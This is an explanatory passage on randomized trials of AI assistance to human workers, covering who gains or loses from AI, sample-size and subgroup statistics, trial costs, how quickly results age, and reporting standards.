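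Blind trust in the assistant probably doesn't explain the top agents' decline, because they used it in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth. Agents usually handle two or three chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that top agents who used the assistant spent longer in their other chats and replied more slowly. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

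In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, AI advice hurt the weaker participants and may have helped the stronger ones. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

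| Business performance before the trial | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. The evidence that the groups differ is better than the evidence that the stronger businesses gained, because the interval for that gain includes zero. According to Columbia Business School, both groups received similar advice, but the weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising.

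*Verified, not generated* suggests an explanation that could reconcile these results. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. It widens them or does harm when users have to judge for themselves what to accept. The trial in Argentina fits the first case. When participants answered one email with GPT-4.1's help, the gap between the more and less educated fell from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways. It also doesn't account for the top agents at Alibaba, who did worse with a tool that helped their colleagues.

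### Radiologists and the role of luck

Hospitals might want to give AI only to the radiologists who would benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify them. They analysed data on 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Across radiologists, the effect of AI ranged from reducing average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100.

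Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit. When Yu and colleagues used all three to split the radiologists into groups expected to gain more and less, the two groups gained 0.07 and 0.09 points. The AI's accuracy was a better predictor. Radiologists gained more on cases where its prediction was closer to the truth, and inaccurate predictions worsened their performance.

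Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either, although a careless analysis would have suggested that it did, because of regression to the mean. Suppose all radiologists are equally skilled and solve 10 of 20 cases on average, with or without the AI. By luck, some solve 7 without it and others solve 13. When they work with the AI, both groups average 10, so it seems to help the "weak" radiologists solve three more cases and make the "strong" ones solve three fewer.

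Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring unaided skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more (p < 0.001). With separate patients, the relationship between unaided skill and gain was no longer significant.

Regression to the mean may also have affected the Alibaba results. Some agents were in the bottom fifth because of bad luck in the weeks before the trial, and their ratings would have risen anyway. Comparing them with bottom-fifth agents in the control arm would solve this, because both groups' ratings would rise. But Ni and colleagues' equation for the average effect adjusts only for changes over time that all agents share. If they adjusted the results for each fifth in the same way, both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top are probably exaggerated. Their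 results imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise a bottom-fifth agent's rating by 2.1 points out of five, which seems too large an effect. Luck is less likely to explain why the top agents' customers came back with the same problem slightly more often, since the researchers had not used that measure to form the groups.

Later reviews of medical imaging don't settle whether junior or senior clinicians gain more from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior clinicians using AI, after adjustment for the type of scan. That comparison doesn't measure how much each group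 gained from AI.

### Tasks where developers expected AI to help

Effects can also differ between tasks done by the same people. METR's late-2025 trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, because developers did not submit them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, used the published data to look for signs that the effect differed among the remaining tasks.

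Across all tasks, TFD estimated that AI cut completion time by 6%. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before randomization, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%.

If the difference is real, developers have some idea which tasks AI will speed up, and METR's worry about withheld tasks is justified. But TFD gives no confidence intervals, and METR's estimate for the new developers was uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so a gap of 7 points between two subsets could easily be chance. TFD also tried other ways of dividing the tasks and, for part of the analysis, aimed for a cutoff that leaned towards larger speedups. A one-hour cutoff also selects long tasks, since AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 30 minutes.

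TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped those about as much as it helped the biggest beneficiaries in the data, which gave a saving of 20%. The result depends almost entirely on these assumptions, because nobody timed the missing tasks.

### Familiarity with AI

Some people may gain more because they are better at using AI. In a trial at Texas A&M University, reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students, mostly engineers, spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. One arm could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT arm did better on average in the final exam. Students' ratings of their own skill with AI predicted who gained most, while grades and earlier knowledge did not. Those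 who rated themselves low gained little or did worse.

A self-rating may partly measure confidence. The design may also have exaggerated the importance of skill, because students who struggled with ChatGPT could not use a textbook or a search engine instead, which they could do in ordinary work.

Other evidence on prior experience with AI is mixed. Otis and colleagues found no difference in effect between entrepreneurs who had used ChatGPT before and those who had not, and Yu and colleagues found no difference by radiologists' experience with AI tools. In the first, non-randomized stage of their experiment, Borg and colleagues estimated that habitual AI users worked 56% faster with an assistant, while the median saving for all users was 31%. Practice may not explain that gap, because developers may become habitual users when AI suits the way they already work.

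Unlike education or years in a profession, familiarity with AI can change within weeks. Alibaba's agents used their assistant more and more over the four weeks of the trial. Suppose an AI adds 10 points to the scores of practised users and 2 points to those of beginners. If half the participants in a trial are practised, the average effect is 6 points. If 90% are practised in a second trial two years later, the same AI has an average effect of 9.2 points. Someone comparing the two trials could mistake the difference for progress in the models.

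Researchers therefore need to measure familiarity before they assign people to arms. If they measure it afterwards, the AI arm will have had more practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying the random assignment by AI literacy and expertise.

### How many participants?

Before a trial begins, researchers choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect, δ. If each arm has n people and scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have a good chance of a significant result, δ must be several times that large. Solving for n gives

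n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ²

Here z_α/2 depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual threshold of 0.05. The term z_β depends on power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3², or about 175 people per arm.

| Effect in standard deviations | People per arm, threshold 0.05 | People per arm, threshold 0.005 |
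|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |

Halving δ, the effect a trial is designed to detect, quadruples the required sample, so the choice of δ matters more than any other term in the formula. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers have no better estimate.

The same guidelines, published in 2026, propose a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The proposal follows a 2018 one for science in general. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 10 are real. With 80% power, they detect eight of those. At a threshold of 0.05, they also get four or five false positives among the other 90, so more than a third of their discoveries are wrong. At 0.005, they average about half a false positive, and only about 5% of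 their discoveries are wrong.

By this standard, METR's finding that AI slowed developers down in early 2025 would count only as suggestive, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. The stricter threshold requires a sample about 70% larger. A team that can recruit only 175 people per arm would have a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, down from 80%. The stricter threshold also protects only against chance findings, so it would not have helped with the tasks that METR's developers held back.

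### Comparing two subgroups

Finding out whether novices gain more than experts takes a much larger trial than finding out whether people gain on average. Suppose a trial has N people, divided equally between the arms, and half of each arm are novices. The variances below measure how uncertain each estimate is.

| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average effect on everyone | 4σ²/N |
| Effect on novices alone | 8σ²/N |
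| Effect on novices minus effect on experts | 16σ²/N |

Splitting a trial into two equal subgroups doubles the variance of each estimated effect, because each subgroup has only half the people. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the estimated difference has four times the variance of the estimated average effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference between subgroups as to detect an average effect of the same size.

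For example, if AI helps novices by 0.45 and experts by 0.15, the average effect is 0.3 and so is the difference between the groups. Detecting the average effect takes about 175 people per arm, but detecting the difference takes about 700. If novices gain 0.375 and experts 0.225, the average is the same but the difference is half as large, and detecting it takes about 2,800 people per arm, 16 times as many as the average effect requires. The Kenyan trial detected a difference with 640 people partly because that difference was about five times as large as the average effect.

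Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by testing each subgroup separately, which can be misleading. Suppose novices gain 6 points and experts gain 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first result is significant and the second is not, but this doesn't show that AI helps only novices. The difference between the two gains is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is not significant. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing this difference directly.

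### Why many tasks don't make up for few people

It is often easier to give each participant more tasks than to find more participants. But a skilled person tends to do well on all of them, so 20 tasks from one person contain less information than one task from each of 20 people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person does m tasks, the trial needs more tasks in total by a factor called the design effect:

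design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 tasks per person and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A trial that would need 175 independent tasks per arm therefore needs about 341, which takes 18 people. The table shows how many people each arm needs as the number of tasks per person rises.

| Tasks per person | People per arm, ρ = 0.05 | People per arm, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 |
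| 5 | 42 | 77 |
| 20 | 18 | 59 |
| 100 | 11 | 54 |

The first few extra tasks help a lot, but the benefit soon runs out. However many tasks each person does, an arm needs at least 175 × ρ people, which is 9 if ρ is 0.05 and 53 if it is 0.3. (The smallest numbers in the table are a little too low, because the formula assumes large samples.)

The Alibaba trial covered 2.56 million chats, about 430 per agent. If ρ were 0.05, those chats would contain as much information as roughly 114,000 independent ones. Ni and colleagues allowed for this by treating each agent's results as a cluster.

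The formula applies when each person stays in one arm. METR instead randomized tasks, so differences in developers' general speed largely cancelled out. It notes that randomizing developers would reduce the trial's power. But AI may help some developers and slow others down, and adding tasks can't average out that variation. If the effect of AI varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 16 developers give a standard error of at least 20/√16 = 5 points. Even with unlimited tasks, the average effect on developers in general would be uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

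### Hunting for subgroups

Researchers can divide participants by age, sex, experience, education and other traits. If AI makes no difference to anyone and researchers run 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a paper reports only that result, it will appear to have found a real effect.

Yu and colleagues' study shows how this can happen. They tested whether unaided skill predicted the benefit of AI for each of the 15 findings on the X-rays. It seemed to for three, but none of these results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

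To guard against this, researchers can register their subgroups before they collect data. A useful registration states exactly how they will define each group, which outcome they will compare and how they will test the difference. Cruces and colleagues registered their education groups this way. Otis and colleagues registered splits by business performance, gender and earlier ChatGPT use. They did not correct for running three tests, but multiplying the p-value for business performance by three to correct for this gives about 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter one of 0.005.

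A registered comparison can still be too imprecise to be useful if the subgroup is small. Researchers can keep exploring their data after registration, provided they say which results they had not planned. Otis and colleagues did this when they tried to explain why weaker entrepreneurs did worse. Their 2024 draft suggested that these entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. The journal version attributes the difference to which advice the entrepreneurs followed, and says the questions they asked don't appear to explain it.

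## What does a trial cost, and how long does its result stay useful?

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations needs about 350 people. If they are professionals who each work for six hours, the researchers pay for 2,100 hours. That comes to $315,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial with developers, or $105,000 at the $50 an hour it paid in its second.

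Grading adds to the cost of a trial. Suppose 350 participants write three answers each, and two experts who charge $150 an hour both spend 20 minutes grading every answer. The grading takes 700 hours and costs another $105,000. This is one reason researchers like outcomes that a computer can record, such as time.

Before a trial starts, researchers have to design the tasks, test them on a few people, get approval from an ethics board and recruit participants. When METR emailed people for a survey of technical workers in early 2026, about 2% responded. At that rate, recruiting 350 participants would take 17,500 emails. Some professionals are also too expensive to recruit. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with students instead of practising lawyers for this reason.

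During a trial, researchers have to give the AI to one arm and keep it from the other. In a laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues lent participants Chromebooks and blocked chatbots for the control arm on both the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help. Staff need salaries throughout, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that even small pilots like the one at Los Alamos can take months to plan and run.

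### METR's bill for its first trial

Becker and colleagues report 246 tasks that took two hours on average, or about 492 hours of work. At $150 an hour, the developers earned roughly $74,000 for it. METR also paid each developer for up to two hours of listing tasks, which adds at most $4,800. These totals are estimates from the published hours and pay rate.

The full cost was higher. METR stopped collecting work from three other developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating, but still paid all three in full. It offered 88 outside experts up to $50 or $100 each for accurate forecasts of the result. It also paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. Staff held an onboarding call and an exit interview with every developer, and most developers also had one to four check-in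 calls.

METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because working without it will take comparatively more effort. Suppose a task takes two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. At $150 an hour, each completed task costs researchers $300 in the AI arm and $3,000 in the control arm. Choosing shorter tasks would save money but leave out the work where AI makes the most difference.

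### Laboratories, clinics and benchmarks

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million in total, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an article by someone who helped run it (METR, 2026). If all 153 novices had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, the cost would come to about $80 per participant per hour in the laboratory. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. The article's author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle to further trials than money.

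Building a benchmark can be just as expensive, according to the same article, which puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, at $2.9 million and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. Scoring another model on an existing benchmark is much cheaper. If a benchmark has 300 questions, a model answers each one ten times, and each answer uses 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for), the whole run costs $375 at $25 per million tokens. To test another model in a trial, researchers have to recruit and pay new participants.

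A benchmark's cost per useful score depends on how long it stays informative. If developers score 20 models on a $2.9 million benchmark, each score costs $145,000. If models outperform experts after only two releases, low scores can no longer provide reassurance about later models, and each useful score costs $1.45 million. METR argues that most benchmarks now reach that point within months.

METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it is easy to add another model for participants to use. That is true when participants can choose among several models, as they could in the laboratory, but to learn which model helps more, researchers would need another arm with its own participants.

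Clinical trials can have much larger budgets but cost far less per patient. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes PRISM, an American trial that will randomly assign hundreds of thousands of mammograms to a radiologist working alone or with AI. The $16 million budget works out at tens of dollars per mammogram. The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced £11 million for EDITH, a British trial planned to include 660,000 women, or about £17 per woman. These trials study screening that would happen anyway, so their budgets don't have to cover the radiologists' ordinary work. They need so many women because screening finds only a few cancers per thousand women screened.

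PRISM will use Transpara, the program from the Swedish MASAI trial, where it made most second readings unnecessary. In PRISM, a single radiologist reads each mammogram with or without AI, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The Swedish result therefore doesn't establish whether AI is worthwhile when only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### How many models later?

Developers have often released newer models by the time researchers publish a trial.

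| Trial | Models tested | Data collected | Published | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' diagnoses | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Late 2023 | October 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| METR's first trial | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (the latter from February 2025) | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 4 |
| Laboratory novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |

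A published trial rarely describes the latest model. METR published within weeks of finishing its trial, but Anthropic had released Claude 4 while the trial was running. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic alone had gone from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Version numbers are a crude measure of progress, since companies decide what to call each release.

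Journal publication can add years to a trial's timeline. The Boston Consulting Group trial came out as a working paper in 2023 but did not appear in a journal until 2026.

In medicine, outcomes can take years to appear. According to the University of Warwick, EDITH, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening, should last four years, and researchers will follow the women for four years after their screening to see who develops cancer. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing of five AI systems would start in April 2025. In late November, the trial's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), still listed it as "not yet recruiting". Hospitals may therefore have replaced the tested software by the time the results appear.

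AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run a long trial on each one. METR's article proposes large trials about every six months, with benchmarks for the models released in between. If a trial showed that people gained more from AI than the benchmarks had suggested, companies could then tighten their safeguards. This works only if a few months of extra risk are tolerable and the release is reversible. A company can add restrictions to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

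Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million if each cost as much as the laboratory trial. If publication also took as long as it did for that trial, each result would appear about when the next trial was finishing. The article's author expects later trials to be faster because researchers have learned how to run them.

### What ages fast, and what might not

An estimate of the speedup from AI can go out of date within a year, because the speedup depends heavily on the model. The median respondent to METR's survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR suspects these answers are too high. But if even half of the rise between 2025 and 2026 was real, an estimate from early 2025 was a poor guide by early 2026.

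A finding about how people behave, such as overreliance, may stay useful longer. A newer model gives wrong advice less often, but people may be just as likely to follow the wrong advice it does give. If so, researchers could combine an old trial's estimate of how people respond to errors with the new model's error rate.

This is a hypothesis, and it may be wrong. People may check a model less carefully after seeing it be right for months, and a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot. But experience may also teach people when to be suspicious. Researchers could test this by repeating a trial with planted errors every year. Because the wrong advice is a fixed text, they could show it unchanged to new participants of the same kind. Any change in deference would then have to come from a change in the people.

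Results from a control arm may also stay useful. The laboratory trial measured how often novices succeed with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about. That figure doesn't depend on any model, so it will help researchers interpret later trials. It can't replace a new control arm, though, because later participants may be more capable and the internet will have changed.

### Cheaper trials

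When a company uses a lottery to decide who gets new software first, researchers get a control group without paying anyone to take part, but they usually have to accept the company's choice of tool and timetable. If the company instead introduces the software region by region, the comparison is fair only if the order was unrelated to how skilled or enthusiastic the staff were.

Trials can also run inside software that people already use. The software assigns people to arms and records what they do, which is how Alibaba's trial could cover 2.56 million customer-service chats. It records only what happens on the screen, so researchers in the Kenyan trial could see in the medical record what a clinical officer prescribed, but had to phone patients to learn whether they had recovered.

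Researchers who design their own trials could share the cost of building tasks. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want groups of organizations to build shared task libraries, and one spoke of "huge economies of scale". If a set of tasks costs $200,000 to build and ten teams use it, each team's share is $20,000. Shared tasks also make results easier to compare. But a task may fit one workplace and not another, and if it measures the wrong thing, all ten trials will have the same flaw. Popular tasks may also end up in models' training data.

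A standing pool of participants would save on recruitment, but it would suit experienced professionals better than novices, who are no longer novices after one trial (the laboratory participants had up to 156 hours of practice). People also leave, as six of METR's 16 developers did before its second trial. Those who stay would get used to the tasks and to working with AI, so their results could gradually become less typical of other workers.

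### Evidence without a control group

Surveys are the simplest alternative to trials, but they can still be expensive. METR paid about 70% of the 349 people in its survey an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. That is about two-thirds of the estimated pay for the 16 developers in its first trial. The survey let METR hear from far more people and ask about all of their work, including tasks that nobody would agree to do without AI.

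Unlike a trial, the survey provided no way to check the answers. Respondents' estimates were moderately consistent with one another, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. METR looked closely at seven people who had said, on at least two questions, that the value of their work had increased tenfold or more. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and it is confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged the effect of AI, or they may have overcorrected.

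Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, instead studied the work records of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each code change, three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make it without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It added up these hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the daily totals exceeded 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier.

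The 2% is only two days out of 101, because the project had recently started. In the following quarter the share was 0.7% of 422 days, so the rise since then is more than tenfold. The trend is probably more reliable than the level. The three models' estimates put the changes in nearly the same order of size, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Even the trend would be misleading if AI had made the code longer without making it more useful and the models had counted the extra length as extra work.

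Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. The method also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as engineers getting to know the project better.

Simulated users cost even less, but the Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed that they are a poor substitute for people. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using them instead to test a trial before anyone takes part. An AI agent could work through the tasks and reveal an unclear instruction or an unintended shortcut. This might cost a few dollars and avoid discovering the flaw halfway through the trial, when weeks of participants' work might have to be thrown away.

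### What a report has to state

Readers can apply a result to a different model or workplace only if they know exactly what the researchers tested, and this information is often missing. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that AI companies' reports on their models don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan.

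Medicine has long had standards for reporting trials. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials, and SPIRIT is its counterpart for trial plans. Both have had versions for AI since 2020. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. Researchers following SPIRIT-AI describe in advance what the system is for, what data it will receive and how they will handle updates.

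According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, both standards assume a medical setting and a system that doesn't change. They don't cover, for example, control participants who can open a chatbot on their phones. STREAM (McCaslin et al.), the standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, is mainly for benchmarks and includes only preliminary advice on human trials, in an appendix.

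*Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines, on topics from the power calculation to publishing the data. Several of them make results easier to reuse. Researchers should report means, standard deviations and the number of people in each arm, so that others can pool the trial with similar ones. Researchers should also share the prompts and instructions, and disclose any support from the company whose product they tested, including free access to its models.

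The guidelines also come with a template for stating a result in one sentence. It has places for the people and the task, the AI they could use, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the dates. It ends by saying where the result may not apply. For the laboratory trial, the sentence could read:

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model making a virus, assigned to either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, an estimated difference of −1.4 percentage points (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Applying this result to newer models, trained biologists or other procedures requires more evidence.

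The data are compatible with novices succeeding a quarter as often with AI as without it, or more than two and a half times as often, so they don't show that AI fails to help novices.

Comparing people by assignment also means using an intention-to-treat estimate, which counts everyone in their assigned group regardless of attendance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI kept cells alive, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference (one-sided p = 0.025). Among all 153, the difference was smaller and just missed significance (p = 0.059). The larger difference may be biased for or against one arm, because AI could have affected who kept coming.

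A one-sentence summary of a trial can't include every condition that affects whether its result can be reused. The models in this trial ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, and all participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to arms. A novice using the public version of the same model without that training might get less help.

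*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has piloted its guidelines or studied whether following them improves research. It also says that the guidelines depend on one another too much for a team to adopt only the easy ones, and that some teams may find them demanding. The stricter significance threshold alone would raise the total paid to participants in the six-hour trial with professionals from $315,000 to about $533,000.
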